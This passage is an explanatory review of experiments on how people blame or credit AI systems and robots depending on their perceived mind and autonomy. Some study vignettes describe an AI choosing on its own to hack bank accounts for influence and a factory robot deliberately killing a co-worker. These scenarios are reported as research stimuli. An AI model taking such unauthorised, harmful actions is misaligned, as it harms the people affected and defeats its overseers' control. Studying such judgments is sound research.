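In two experiments about polluted groundwater, researchers varied what a robot knew or could understand, rather than its hobbies or personality. They started from the legal idea of *mens rea*, or a guilty mind, which covers states such as intention, knowledge and recklessness.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), Jarvis manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot that "can make its own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. The season is then either dry, and many people fall ill, or so rainy that nobody does. Each of the 513 participants read one of the 12 combinations and rated Jarvis's blame, knowledge and desire to pollute on scales from 1 to 7.

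Whether Jarvis knew about the risk affected blame far more than anything else, accounting for about 22% of the variation left over by the other factors, compared with about 4% for whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Participants blamed all three more when Jarvis knew about the risk. They also did not treat the robot's knowledge as a figure of speech. Stuart and Kneer asked them to rate four statements: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it in quotation marks, had information about it, or was aware of it. People speaking loosely about the robot should have preferred the more cautious wordings for it, but participants did not.

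This fits the Path Model of Blame, in which people consider what an agent knew and intended before deciding how much to blame it. But participants learned from the story what the robot knew. The experiment therefore shows that people take a robot's knowledge into account when told about it, not that they would attribute knowledge to a robot unprompted.

Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, went a step further and varied what the robot was able to understand. In every version, Jarvis the robot is aware of a 20% risk that the fertilizer will pollute the groundwater and uses it anyway. The 347 participants read about one of three robots:

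- An unsophisticated robot has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but does not work with the concepts of pollution or human health.
- A semi-sophisticated robot has those two concepts as well. It can also hold a conversation and form hypotheses about what people are thinking.
- A sophisticated robot has all of this and something like emotions, which it learns by linking "distress", for example, to a low battery or an overheated motor.

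Participants blamed the unsophisticated robot much less than the other two, and were much less willing to agree that it knew it was putting people's health at risk. The emotions made no difference to either judgement. Kneer and Stuart conclude that a robot needs some understanding of human minds to meet the threshold for blame, since a robot that doesn't know what harm is can't really know that it is risking harm.

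The design can't support such a precise conclusion, because the semi-sophisticated robot gained several abilities at once. The concept of human health might have been enough to raise blame, without any insight into what people think. The unsophisticated robot is also close to a contradiction, since it is aware of a risk of pollution but can't use the concept of pollution. Most readers would reasonably decide that it didn't know what it was doing. Even so, the result is more useful than the one about Tay, because it concerns abilities that real systems could have or lack, and the effect on blame was fairly large.

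### Does the company get less blame?

A humanlike AI would matter more in practice if it took blame away from the people behind it. Joo calls this moral scapegoating and found some sign of it, but only for the company and only when participants divided the blame among the parties. In the second study, where participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale, they found the company slightly more at fault when the AI was humanlike (p = .08).

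Part of the drop in the company's share of the blame is arithmetic. If each rating in the second study is counted from the "not at all" end of the scale and the averages are converted to shares of a total, the company's share falls from 31.3% to 30.7%, even though participants rated it more at fault. Arithmetic explains only part of the drop in the third study. The company's share fell by 6.3 percentage points, but it would have fallen by only about 1.4 if the AI's gain had come from everyone else in proportion. A two-tailed p-value of .09 doesn't settle whether the rest is a real shift or chance. Some of what the company lost went to the programmer, whose share rose by nearly three points.

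Joo suggests that companies escape blame more easily than programmers because companies have complex, opaque structures, while a programmer is too close to the system to claim that it acted alone. This explanation is speculative, and the difference it explains may not exist. Joo also notes that even the humanlike AI got much less blame than the company.

Kneer and Stuart provide better evidence of scapegoating because they asked about the company on separate scales. They report that people blame a company less when it uses a more sophisticated robot, but the drop was small and narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance (p = .055). Participants did judge the company clearly less reckless and its conduct clearly less wrong.

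But this doesn't necessarily mean that blame moved from the company to the robot. The question was about the company's decision to have Jarvis manage the fields, and putting a robot in charge of a dangerous chemical is a worse decision if the robot doesn't understand human health. Similarly, a farm deserves more criticism for hiring an incompetent manager than for hiring a competent one who behaves badly, but that difference doesn't make the competent manager a scapegoat.

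Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022) also used separate scales in three experiments about a factory robot, reported in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They found that people who saw more mind in the robot blamed its developers and the company about as much as others did, or very slightly less (the strongest correlation was −0.16). They conclude that blaming one party more doesn't necessarily mean blaming another less.

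### Credit for a portrait

Nearly all of this research is about harm. The main evidence on credit is an experiment in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020). It was inspired by *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that Christie's had estimated at $10,000 and sold for $432,500 in October 2018. The paper recounts how the Paris art collective Obvious selected, printed and sold the image, which was generated by an algorithm. Obvious had apparently reused code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer. Neither Barrat nor the researchers who had invented the method got any of the money. Obvious told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art".

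In their first study, participants read about a similar artwork with four kinds of human contributor: an artist who trained the algorithm, a curator who chose the image and took it to auction, a technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, and a crowd who produced the material it learned from. Half the participants read that the work sold at a prestigious auction house, and the rest read that it broke copyright law and led to a fine.

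Participants who saw the AI as more humanlike held it more responsible for the fine, with a correlation of 0.50. The correlation for the sale was only 0.21 and could be due to chance (p = .077). Perceived mind may therefore matter more for blame than for credit. That would fit Longin and colleagues' suggestion, from their experiment on the driving assistant, that people are stricter about what can deserve blame than about what can deserve credit.

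Participants who saw the AI as more humanlike also gave more responsibility to the technologist and the crowd. They gave the artist about the same amount as other participants did, so the artist's share of the total was smaller.

In the second study, Epstein and colleagues described the AI to some participants as a tool that a human artist used, and to others as an artist in its own right. Participants given the second description assigned more responsibility to the AI and the technologist, and less to the human artist. Participants also divided about $400,000 in prize money or fines among the four kinds of human contributor. Those told that the AI was an artist allocated more to the technologist and less to the human artist. These shifts were similar for good and bad outcomes.

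This is firmer evidence than Joo's that describing an AI as humanlike can reduce the recognition a person gets. It also casts doubt on the idea that an AI takes responsibility away from people in general, since one person lost recognition while another gained it. The pattern makes sense if participants were working out who had done what. If the AI is a tool, the person using it is the artist, but if the AI is the artist, the person who built it looks more like the source of its talent and the person who ran it has less to do.

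The second study can't isolate the effect of perceived mind for the same reason. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions differed in what the AI did as well as in how humanlike the language was. Participants also rated the AI's responsibility for a successful sale, but the prize money went only to humans. Responsibility for a success is close to credit, but someone could hold a program responsible for a fine portrait without thinking it deserves praise.

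Drawing attention to an AI's mind may even lower opinions of its work. In a study of 140 people, Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (*On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, 2021) found that participants judged AI-made art less favourably after being asked to think about whether the system had a mind. This is probably because the question reminded them how little mind they thought it had.

### Reactions to ordinary errors

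Most AI errors are more mundane than racist photo tags or poisoned water. Marketing researchers have studied how customers react to these everyday errors, and their results seem to conflict at first.

Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that people reacted less negatively to a company when an algorithm made an error than when a person did. In one study, 403 people read about an investment firm. Their average attitude to the firm was 3.63 when a human manager's mistake had lost clients money and 4.55 when an algorithm's mistake had. When there was no error, the two versions of the firm scored about the same. In another study, people could donate part of a 150-cent payment to the World Health Organization through an electronics retailer whose fundraising advertisement had referred to a "Chinese Virus". They gave an average of 20.7 cents if an algorithm had designed the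 advertisement and 7.8 cents if managers had. The project had ten studies with 2,999 participants in total, according to *Sorry, Siri*, from the McCombs School of Business.

Srinivasan and Abi attribute this to perceived agency. In a study about faulty cruise control in Fiat Chrysler cars, they ran a mediation test, which checks whether one factor affects an outcome through another. They report that people saw less agency in the algorithm than in employees, and therefore held it less responsible and reacted less harshly to the brand. But employees also differ from algorithms in other ways. They represent the company, and their errors may look like signs of bad management.

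Another of their findings is more telling because it compares algorithms with each other. People reacted more harshly to the company when the algorithm was humanlike. If a humanlike algorithm served as a scapegoat, it would absorb the blame and the company would look better. Attitude to a brand isn't the same as blame, but this result gives little reason to think a company can deflect blame by making its algorithm more humanlike.

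Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022), in *Blame the Bot*, studied a customer service chatbot with a woman's name, a cartoon portrait and a page listing her likes and dislikes. They had records of 461,689 chats with a telecommunications company, and customers had rated 34,639 of them from one to five stars. Every customer met the same chatbot, so the researchers counted how often people used its name, as a sign that they were treating it as human. The researchers measured anger by counting angry words.

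Among angry customers, those who treated the chatbot as more human were less satisfied. Other customers didn't show this pattern, and Hadi, one of the researchers, reported in an earlier summary, *Humanizing Chatbots* (2019), that those who treated the chatbot as more human were more satisfied. The measure is rough, because an angry person may well use a name to scold. Four experiments support the result, though. In one, the humanlike chatbot didn't harm the company's image if it solved the problem, and in another, the effect disappeared when people expected less of the chatbot. Crolic and colleagues conclude that a humanlike chatbot raises hopes of competent help, and that angry customers punish it when it disappoints them.

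In *Robots at Work* (2021), Yam, Bigman and colleagues found that seeing a mind in a robot can make people more forgiving. When the service went wrong at a hotel staffed by robots, guests who thought the robots could feel were less dissatisfied than guests who didn't. The researchers found the same in a laboratory experiment.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies examined different aspects of mind and measured different reactions. Srinivasan and Abi examined whether the machine seemed able to intend and act, and measured attitudes to the company. Crolic and colleagues focused on how competent the chatbot seemed, and measured satisfaction. Yam and colleagues also measured satisfaction, but the difference came from whether the machine seemed to have feelings.

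### Do agency and experience pull in opposite directions?

Yam and colleagues found that people judged service failures less harshly when they saw the AI as able to feel, as the researchers had predicted, on the reasoning that an agent with feelings invites sympathy. They had also predicted that people would be harsher when they saw the AI as able to think, because it should have known better, but the results did not support this.

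Research on blame gives the idea even less support. In two papers, people who saw more feeling in a machine assigned it more responsibility or blame. When Joo put both dimensions into one model in the first study, each extra point of perceived experience was associated with 4.1 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI, compared with 1.0 for each extra point of perceived agency. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba found that perceived experience, but not perceived agency, linked a robot's apparent intentions to the blame it got.

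One explanation is that people think a moral agent needs feelings. Joo argues that an agent must understand other people's emotions to grasp how its actions affect them. People could then blame an AI for callousness if it seems to have feelings, but would see it as merely defective if it seems to have none.

But describing a machine as able to feel has done little to increase blame. Neither the emotions Kneer and Stuart gave their sophisticated robot nor the feelings Zhang and colleagues described in their stories about Alice had an effect. So feelings predict blame mainly when participants perceive them without being told about them. The descriptions may have been unconvincing, since few readers will sympathise with a robot whose distress is described as an overheated motor.

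The people who see feelings in an AI may also be unusual. The average rating of experience in Joo's first study was 1.6 on a scale that starts at 1, so most participants must have chosen an answer at or near the bottom. Those who gave a photo program a 3 or 4 for emotions may tend to treat software as a person, and may blame it for that reason. They may also tend to choose higher numbers whatever the question.

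People can blame an AI and still forgive it. A hotel guest may think the robot at the desk is at fault for losing a booking but decide not to complain because the robot seems upset, as people do with a flustered trainee. None of these researchers measured both reactions to the same error, so nobody knows whether seeing feelings in a robot reduces blame or only the wish to complain.

### Does blame come first?

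People might assign blame first and then see a mind, the reverse of the order assumed so far. The side-effect effect, a well-known result in experimental philosophy, suggests that how bad an outcome is can change what people think about someone's state of mind.

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a park about a company chairman who starts a new programme purely for profit. The chairman has been told that the programme will also harm the environment, and he says he doesn't care. 82% of people said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and he cared just as little, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. If people judge machines the same way, they could see more intention in an AI that causes harm than in one that does good, and their moral judgement would partly determine how much mind they see in it.

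Sullivan and Fosso Wamba designed their experiments around a similar idea, using a factory robot called George that works alongside a woman called Lucy. In the first experiment, with 276 participants, George kills Lucy by crushing her head. In one version the robot kills her intentionally, having learned that it works faster without her, and in another it malfunctions. In the second experiment, with 186 participants, George only cuts one or more of her fingers. In the third, with 151, George disrupts production and costs the company about 20% of its profit for the quarter. Participants rated George's agency and experience from 1 to 7.

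| Harm | Agency: accident | Agency: intentional | Experience: accident | Experience: intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy's death | 4.76 | 5.53 | 1.82 | 2.65 |
| A cut to Lucy's hand | 4.99 | 5.49 | 1.94 | 2.82 |
| Lost profit | 5.42 | 5.75 | 2.11 | 2.36 |

People saw more of a mind in George when he injured Lucy on purpose. When the harm was lost profit, the differences were smaller and could be due to chance. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba infer that people see a mind in an AI when it intends to harm a person.

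The experiments don't show that harm itself makes people see a mind in a robot. Lucy died in both versions, and the difference was George's intention. A robot that works out that a colleague is slowing it down has obviously been thinking, so participants who attributed more agency to it were only following the story. The intentional version of the death also mentioned that it was unclear whether George felt remorse, which introduced the idea that George might have feelings. But the story about the cut left that sentence out, and perceived experience still rose by about as much.

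The accidents are a better guide to the effect of harm alone, and they give no sign that worse harm makes people see more mind. People rated George's mind lowest in the story where he killed someone and highest in the one where he lost the company money. The comparison is loose, because each experiment had different participants and, in the story about lost money, George himself decided to change work protocols.

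Stuart and Kneer found similar evidence. Participants blamed the robot less when its fertilizer made people ill than when rain prevented any harm. When people fell ill, but not otherwise, participants were also less sure that the robot had known about the pollution than that a human had. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that after a real disaster people want to hold a human responsible, so they play down the robot's guilty mind and keep looking for someone to blame. The evidence is weak, since the difference in blame between the harmful and harmless robot was barely significant when the robot knew of the risk (p = .047) and not significant when it didn't. But if a robot seems less guilty after doing harm, that is hard to reconcile with the view that harm makes people see a mind.

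How people judge an AI's work can change how much mind they see in it, even when the work harms nobody. In a second study, with 263 people, Lima and colleagues found that participants attributed less agency to an AI system when its images were presented as overvalued.

Joo's experiments are the best evidence that the description of an AI also affects how much people blame it. Participants didn't choose which description to read, so anger at the AI can't explain why those who read about Tay blamed it more. The size of the effect is also plausible. Tony's description raised perceived mind by 0.84 points, which at the rate found in the first study should have added about 3.2 percentage points to the AI's share of responsibility, and the actual increase was 4.4. Given the small sample, the agreement may be partly luck.

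Random assignment shows that the description affected people's judgments, but not that it did so by changing how much mind they saw in the AI. Participants in all three studies rated the AI's mind only after reading what it had done, when they may already have decided how bad it was. A mediation test on these ratings would not solve the problem, because it assumes that perceived mind influences judgments and not the reverse. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba ran such a test and concede that the influence could run the other way. Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by asking people about the AI's mind before they learn of any harm, and asking some of them again afterwards.

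## Is it perceived mind or perceived autonomy that matters?

Descriptions that make an AI seem to have more of a mind often make it seem freer too. Joo's humanlike AI could make intentional decisions, so participants may have blamed it more because of its mental abilities, or because it seemed to have chosen freely to show violent videos to a child. Some researchers think the impression of freedom matters more. They argue that people judging a harm consider who was free to act otherwise, and that even a clever system was not free if it was only following orders.

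People already judge one another this way. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, point to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which the mechanics got less blame than the executives who had pressured them. The mechanics had less choice than the executives, but presumably nobody thought they had less of a mind.

Perceived autonomy is a judgement about how free a system is to choose its own goals or means. It overlaps with perceived agency, but agency is a set of abilities that a system keeps from job to job, whereas autonomy also depends on the job. One company may let a coding agent delete files without asking, while another requires the same agent to get approval first. If a manager at the second company approves a disastrous deletion, people may well blame the agent less than they would at the first, even though its abilities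 are the same.

### An AI that follows orders

Carro and Lagnado tested the idea by changing how much the AI decided for itself in their story about hacked bank accounts. About 160 people each read one of three versions and rated the AI and its user, Henry Brown, on separate scales from 0 to 100. In one version, Brown tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank. In another, he asks only for quick money, and the AI decides to hack the bank. In the third, he gives no instruction and just mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign. The AI, which has come to value influence over society, decides by itself to get money and to hack the bank for it.

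| What the AI chooses | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the means | 47 | 87 |
| The means | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the means | 73 | 49 |

The AI committed the same crime each time, but participants blamed it 27 points more when it chose the crime than when Brown ordered it. The order only partly excused the AI, which still got 47 points of blame when it obeyed, about as many as Brown got for an innocent request.

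The 27-point rise fits the autonomy account, but perceived mind could also have contributed to it. An AI that interprets a vague request, compares its options and picks the most efficient one shows more planning than one that carries out an order. Carro and Lagnado did not ask participants how much mind they saw in the AI, but they did ask how far it could have foreseen the harm. That rating rose from 52 to 69 when the AI chose the means. Foresight is a mental ability, so participants seem to have attributed more mind to the AI when it had more autonomy.

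Letting the AI choose the goal as well did not add to its blame, probably because the goal was harmless. An AI that Brown asks for quick money can already choose between legal and illegal ways of making it, so it could have avoided the harm whether or not it also chose the goal. On this reading, blame depends on freedom over the harmful act, and extra freedom elsewhere makes no difference. A story with a harmful goal, such as ruining the bank, would test this.

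The result is still surprising, because an AI that steals to gain influence has worse reasons than one that steals to please its user. In the Path Model of Blame, selfish reasons add to the blame for an intentional act. The AI that seeks influence also seems to have more of a mind, with values and ambitions of its own. Some participants may not have noticed the change. Brown's rating stayed at 49 even though he had asked for nothing, which suggests that they read the story much as if he had asked. The groups were also small, so the true difference in the AI's blame could be about 11 points in either direction.

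### When a human takes the AI's place

In their next study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. Another 160 people read that an AI had told Brown either to hack the bank or simply to make money, and that Brown had then hacked the bank.

| Part in the crime | Blame when an AI plays it | Blame when a human plays it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 57 | 87 |
| Obeys the order to hack | 47 | 87 |
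| Asks only for money | 26 | 50 |
| Chooses to hack in order to get money | 74 | 94 |

Obeying an order excuses an AI far more than it excuses a person. Participants blamed a human who obeyed a criminal order as much as a human who gave one. Choosing the crime instead of obeying an order raised the AI's blame by 27 points and the human's by only 7, although the human's rating had little room left to rise.

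Carro and Lagnado explain this with the psychologist Mark Alicke's model of culpable control, in which blame depends partly on whether people chose their action freely and whether they wanted and expected its consequences. An AI that hacks on command may seem to have had no choice, whereas a human who complies could have refused and so probably shares the criminal aim. Freedom matters here partly because a free choice reveals something about a person's state of mind, so perceived autonomy and perceived mind are not entirely separate explanations.

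The autonomy account does not fit as well with how participants judged the AI that gives the order. In the story, nobody controls this rogue AI and it is seeking money for its own political campaign, yet participants blamed it 30 points less than a human who gave the same order. This may be partly because a person can ignore an AI's instruction more easily than an AI can ignore a person's. But participants may also have seen less of a mind in the AI, or found its political campaign hard to take seriously.

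### Adding a developer, and dividing the AI in two

Carro and Lagnado tested whether a freer AI takes blame away from its developer by adding a careless developer to the story for another 160 people. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer has found in testing that the AI can attack banks but releases it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the hack, the developer has done too little security testing, and Brown has left the AI unsupervised while he goes grocery shopping.

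| Who chooses the hack | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The AI | 36 | 68 | 82 |

The AI again got more blame when it chose the crime, but the developer's blame hardly changed. This fits earlier research, summarised in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines and expected developers to pay more. It does not show how people would judge a developer who had tested the system properly.

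Carro and Lagnado also compared these ratings with those from the story without a developer. When the AI chose the hack, adding the developer reduced the user's blame from 50 to 36, despite the trip to the shops. The AI's blame fell from 74 to 68, but this change could be due to chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans. The data don't quite support this, because the drop in the user's blame was not reliably larger than the drop in the AI's.

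In the last study, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model, which interprets the request and works out the steps, and an agentic tool, which carries them out. If planning earned blame, the language model should have received more than the tool. When Brown asked only for money, participants gave the tool 79 points of blame and the language model 70. But the tool was following the language model's directions, so the autonomy account doesn't predict this result either. A simpler explanation is that the tool did the stealing. When Brown ordered the hack, the two got almost the same blame, 50 and 48.

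### Sharing responsibility with an AI colleague

Nyilasy and colleagues measured both perceived autonomy and perceived mind, but in different experiments. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a bank employee who assesses loan applications in a team with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit finds that the team has made a mistake, and nothing indicates which member caused it. Participants used a slider to divide the responsibility between the two. Some imagined being the employee, and others read about somebody else.

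| Mistake | Person judged | Human's share beside an AI | Human's share beside a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (first study) | Oneself | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified financial information (second study) | Someone else | 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers (second study) | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| Loans beyond clients' means (third study) | Oneself | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminatory lending (fourth study) | Someone else | 64 | 55 |
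| Discriminatory lending (fourth study) | Oneself | 56 | 45 |

The human's share of responsibility was 7 to 14 points larger when the partner was an AI, even for a trivial filing error and when participants were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues call this AI-induced human responsibility and stress that it overcomes people's usual tendency to protect themselves. The first study only partly supports that claim, because participants paired with an AI took more responsibility than those paired with a colleague (41 points) but still gave themselves slightly less than half.

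The slider measures how blame is split between the human and the AI, so these results cannot show whether people thought the human was more at fault or only that the AI was less so. From the second study on, participants also used a slider to say who should take most of the punishment. Many people would move that slider towards the human simply because a bank cannot discipline software. This may be one reason the first study, which had only one question, about responsibility, found the smallest effect.

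To explain the effect, Nyilasy and colleagues used mediation tests. In the second study, 602 participants indicated on similar sliders which team member had more freedom in planning the work, more say in how to do it and more opportunity to decide alone. The test first checks whether the type of partner changes these autonomy ratings. It did, because the human's score was about 18 points higher beside an AI than beside a colleague. The test then compares people who read about the same type of partner. Among them, each extra point of autonomy for the human went with 0.30 extra points of responsibility. Multiplying the two figures gives the part of the effect that may have come about through autonomy:

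17.62 × 0.30 ≈ 5.3 points

The whole effect was 12.15 points, so perceived autonomy accounts for a little under half of it.

Participants saw much less mind in the AI than in the human colleague, but this difference did not explain how much responsibility they gave the human working with each partner. In the fourth study, 601 participants rated the partner from 1 to 7 on telling right from wrong, understanding how others feel, remembering things and making plans. The AI averaged about 3.6, and the colleague averaged between 4.6 and 5.0. But among people who read about the same type of partner, those who saw more mind in it did not hold the human less responsible. If anything, they held the human slightly more responsible, though this could be chance. In the third study, the researchers had also ruled out the explanation that working with an AI threatens people's sense of their own worth.

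Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that autonomy explains the effect and mind does not, but they never tested the two in the same experiment, and their measures favoured autonomy. Participants rated autonomy and responsibility on the same kind of slider, with the human employee at one end and the partner at the other. Anyone who tends to drag sliders towards the human will produce a link between the two ratings without thinking about autonomy. Participants rated the partner's mind on a different scale, which did not mention the human employee.

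The mind scale may also have been too crude to detect a real effect. All four of its abilities belonged to agency in Gray and colleagues' survey, but understanding how others feel is close to experience, and participants may have thought they were being asked whether the AI has feelings. The scale also includes memory, which may have little to do with blame. If the four abilities affect blame differently, averaging them could hide their effects entirely.

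As in Joo's experiments, the moral judgement may also have influenced the autonomy ratings. Participants divided the responsibility before they rated autonomy, so they may have decided that the human was responsible and then inferred that the human must have been free. A general belief that machines are mere tools could also lower both ratings. None of the four studies was preregistered, so the researchers had not committed to an analysis before they saw the data.

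Even if autonomy explains the effect, that effect comes from comparing an AI with a human, while Joo compared two descriptions of an AI. People could hold an AI less responsible than a human colleague because it has less freedom, and still blame one AI more than another because it seems to have more of a mind.

### Robots, machines and a discarded giraffe

Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, ran a similar test and reached a different conclusion. In two studies, with 145 and 143 people, participants read short accident reports that were identical except that the device involved was labeled either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In one report, the robot or machine is moving a sharp metal rod along a production line when the rod impales a car worker in the shoulder.

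Participants attributed about 0.3 points more agency to the robots than to the machines on a 7-point scale, and blamed them about 0.3 points more. In mediation tests, perceived agency accounted for roughly half of the extra blame. Perceived experience could not explain it, because participants rated both robots and machines as having almost none. In the first study, participants also rated a safety manager, whom they blamed equally whether a robot or a machine was involved.

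The disagreement with Nyilasy and colleagues is partly about terminology. Dawtry and Callan's label contains the word "autonomous", and they measured agency by asking whether the robot could exert self-control and influence the outcome of situations. Someone who believes that a robot runs without supervision could agree that it can do both without thinking it especially intelligent.

Their third study addresses the possibility that people see agency in a robot because they already blame it. The 282 participants read about an armed military robot and rated its agency before learning of any harm, so anger about the harm can't have produced those ratings. They then read about a raid in which the robot opened fire in unclear circumstances and a teenage girl died. Those who read about a more sophisticated version of the robot gave it more agency (4.24 compared with 3.15) and later blamed it more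 (3.53 compared with 2.95). Participants blamed the commanding officer and the robot's operator much more than the robot, and their blame for these two people did not differ between versions. But the sophisticated robot had better sensors and navigation and needed less human oversight, so the study doesn't show which of these mattered.

Freedom can also show in behaviour. *When robots appear to have a mind*, by van der Woerdt and Haselager, drew on the psychologist Bernard Weiner's work on why people feel sorry for a student who fails a test after trying hard but not for one who went out partying. In the experiment, 63 people watched videos of small humanoid robots failing at simple tasks. In one video, a robot loses its grip on a toy giraffe before getting it into a box. In another version, the robot grasps the giraffe properly and then throws it away, so it clearly could have done the job.

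In a study by van der Woerdt and Haselager, participants saw either robots that didn't seem to try or robots that weren't able to succeed. On scales from 1 to 5, those who saw the robots that didn't seem to try attributed more agency to them (2.80 compared with 2.12) and blamed them more (2.04 compared with 1.55). They were also more disappointed in the robots, but no angrier. The difference in blame disappeared when the researchers adjusted for perceived agency, which they defined in their questions as control over the situation and the ability to make decisions.

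This evidence for autonomy is weaker than it looks, because the difference in blame also disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how predictable the robot seemed. A robot that suddenly throws a toy across the room is surprising, and that surprise may lead people to look for thoughts and feelings in it. Participants also hardly distinguished agency from experience, as their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.85. This small study therefore can't separate the effect of perceived freedom from that of perceived mind, but it does show that people react to what a robot does as well as to how a researcher describes it.

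### Can researchers change one without the other?

A description that changes how autonomous an AI seems may also change how much mind people see in it, and vice versa. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) measured the size of these effects in four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people. They varied the autonomy and sentience of an imaginary office assistant called Corion. They define sentience as the capacity to sense and feel, which is close to what other researchers call experience.

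In the first experiment, some participants read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and change its own goals, and others read that it could not. Describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived autonomy from 12 to 75 on a 100-point scale, but it also raised perceived mind by about 28 points. In the second experiment, some participants read that Corion had moods and felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came in. This raised perceived mind by about 45 points and perceived autonomy by about 37, although the description did not mention any power to choose its own goals.

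These figures are a reason to be cautious about the earlier experiments. People who learn only that an AI can feel will make assumptions about its other traits, and may conclude that it is also free.

The last two experiments greatly reduced the problem by telling every participant both whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient, using all four combinations. In the larger experiment, with 1,451 people, the autonomy description accounted for 62% of the variation in perceived autonomy that the other factors did not explain, and the sentience description for only 4%. Researchers can therefore change how autonomous an AI seems with little effect on how much it seems to feel. It is harder to hold perceived mind as a whole constant, because that measure also covers thinking, and the autonomy description still raised it.

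Pauketat and colleagues did not report ratings of how much Corion deserved blame, though their story suited the question well. In it, Corion's boss tells it that it has been blamed for a mistake and must work overtime while its colleagues go home.

### An experiment that would separate the two

The accounts make different predictions when an AI's abilities change but its job does not, or the other way round.

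| Change | If perceived mind matters | If perceived autonomy matters |
|---|---|---|
| The AI understands more but still needs approval for every step | More blame | Little change |
| The AI has the same abilities but no longer needs approval | Little change | More blame |
| A very capable AI carries out a harmful order | Considerable blame | Little blame |

Each account has some support. In Kneer and Stuart's study, a robot had the same job in every version of the story, but people blamed it more when it could understand pollution and human health, which favours perceived mind. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed a self-driving system less when a human was watching it and could step in. The system was presumably just as intelligent with a human on board, so this favours perceived autonomy. Both accounts could easily be right. An AI may need to understand what it is doing before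 people consider blaming it, and how much they blame it may then depend on how much choice it had.

To test this, researchers would have to vary understanding and freedom in the same story. Suppose a bank sets lending criteria that discriminate against people from certain districts, and an AI applies them. Half the participants read that the AI can predict how a refusal will affect a family and can explain why discrimination is wrong. The other half read that it matches patterns without understanding what a loan is. Within each half, some participants read that the AI may depart from the bank's criteria, and others read that it must follow them. Everyone is told about both the AI's understanding and its freedom, so nobody has to guess one from the other.

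The bank writes the same bad criteria in every version. This avoids a weakness in Carro and Lagnado's design, where the AI lost its freedom only because the user had become a criminal. Participants may have blamed the AI less because they could blame the user instead. Here, participants would rate the AI's agency, experience and autonomy before they learned about the refusals. Afterwards they would rate how much they blamed the AI, the bank and the developer on separate scales.

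If only perceived mind matters, an AI that understands the harm might get 60 out of 100 points of blame whether or not it can depart from the criteria, and an AI that only matches patterns might get 30. If only autonomy matters, an AI that can depart from the criteria would get 60 whether or not it understands the harm. If people require both, only an AI that understands the harm and is free to avoid it would get 60, and the other three would get about 30.

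This last pattern is the hardest to detect. If freedom increased blame by a third of a standard deviation, and only for the AI that understands, a reliable test would need more than 1,000 participants, about four times as many as a simple comparison of two groups would. The same design could test how much credit the AI gets, with criteria that find reliable borrowers whom other banks have turned away. The autonomy experiments described here all involve harm or failure, so it is still unknown whether an AI gets more credit for a success that it was free not to achieve.

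## What credit and blame does the person using the AI get?

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, argued that people who use language models can deserve less credit but still deserve blame. Psychologists have since tested whether people actually judge users this way.

### The argument for an asymmetry

The argument is that credit and blame have different standards. A person deserves credit for a good outcome only if they put in some effort, showed some talent or made some sacrifice, but recklessness or negligence is enough to deserve blame for a bad one. A language model lets people produce good text with hardly any effort or skill, so they may not deserve credit for it, but they can still deserve blame if they are careless with it.

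Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest that students may deserve no credit for exam papers written by ChatGPT. They expect a similar problem at work, where people may end up supervising AI systems that produce what skilled workers used to. Nobody would then deserve credit for many of the good results, but the supervisors would still have to answer for the bad ones.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues' argument takes credit away from users who contribute little, but not from everyone who uses AI. Effort, talent and sacrifice are alternative ways to earn credit, so an editor who spots the one good draft among ten shows talent even if a model wrote all ten. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that authorship depends on whether a person's reasons shape the work as it develops, not on how many steps they carry out themselves. By that standard, someone who keeps rejecting a model's suggestions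 in pursuit of an idea has a good claim to the result. Porsdam Mann and colleagues themselves used ChatGPT to produce a brainstorming document before they drafted their paper.

The standard for blame is more secure, since people already blame one another for harm caused by negligence. But AI can change how much blame a user deserves under that standard, because it changes what counts as careless. A doctor who relies on a well-tested system may not be negligent if no reasonable check would have caught its error. A lawyer who files a model's citations without checking them is arguably more careless than one who misremembers a case, because lawyers should know that language models sometimes invent citations.

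People blame one another for carelessness even when no AI is involved, so a user getting more blame than credit doesn't show that AI caused the difference. To test whether it did, researchers have to compare the same person with and without AI and see whether credit falls while blame stays the same.

### Robin's blog post

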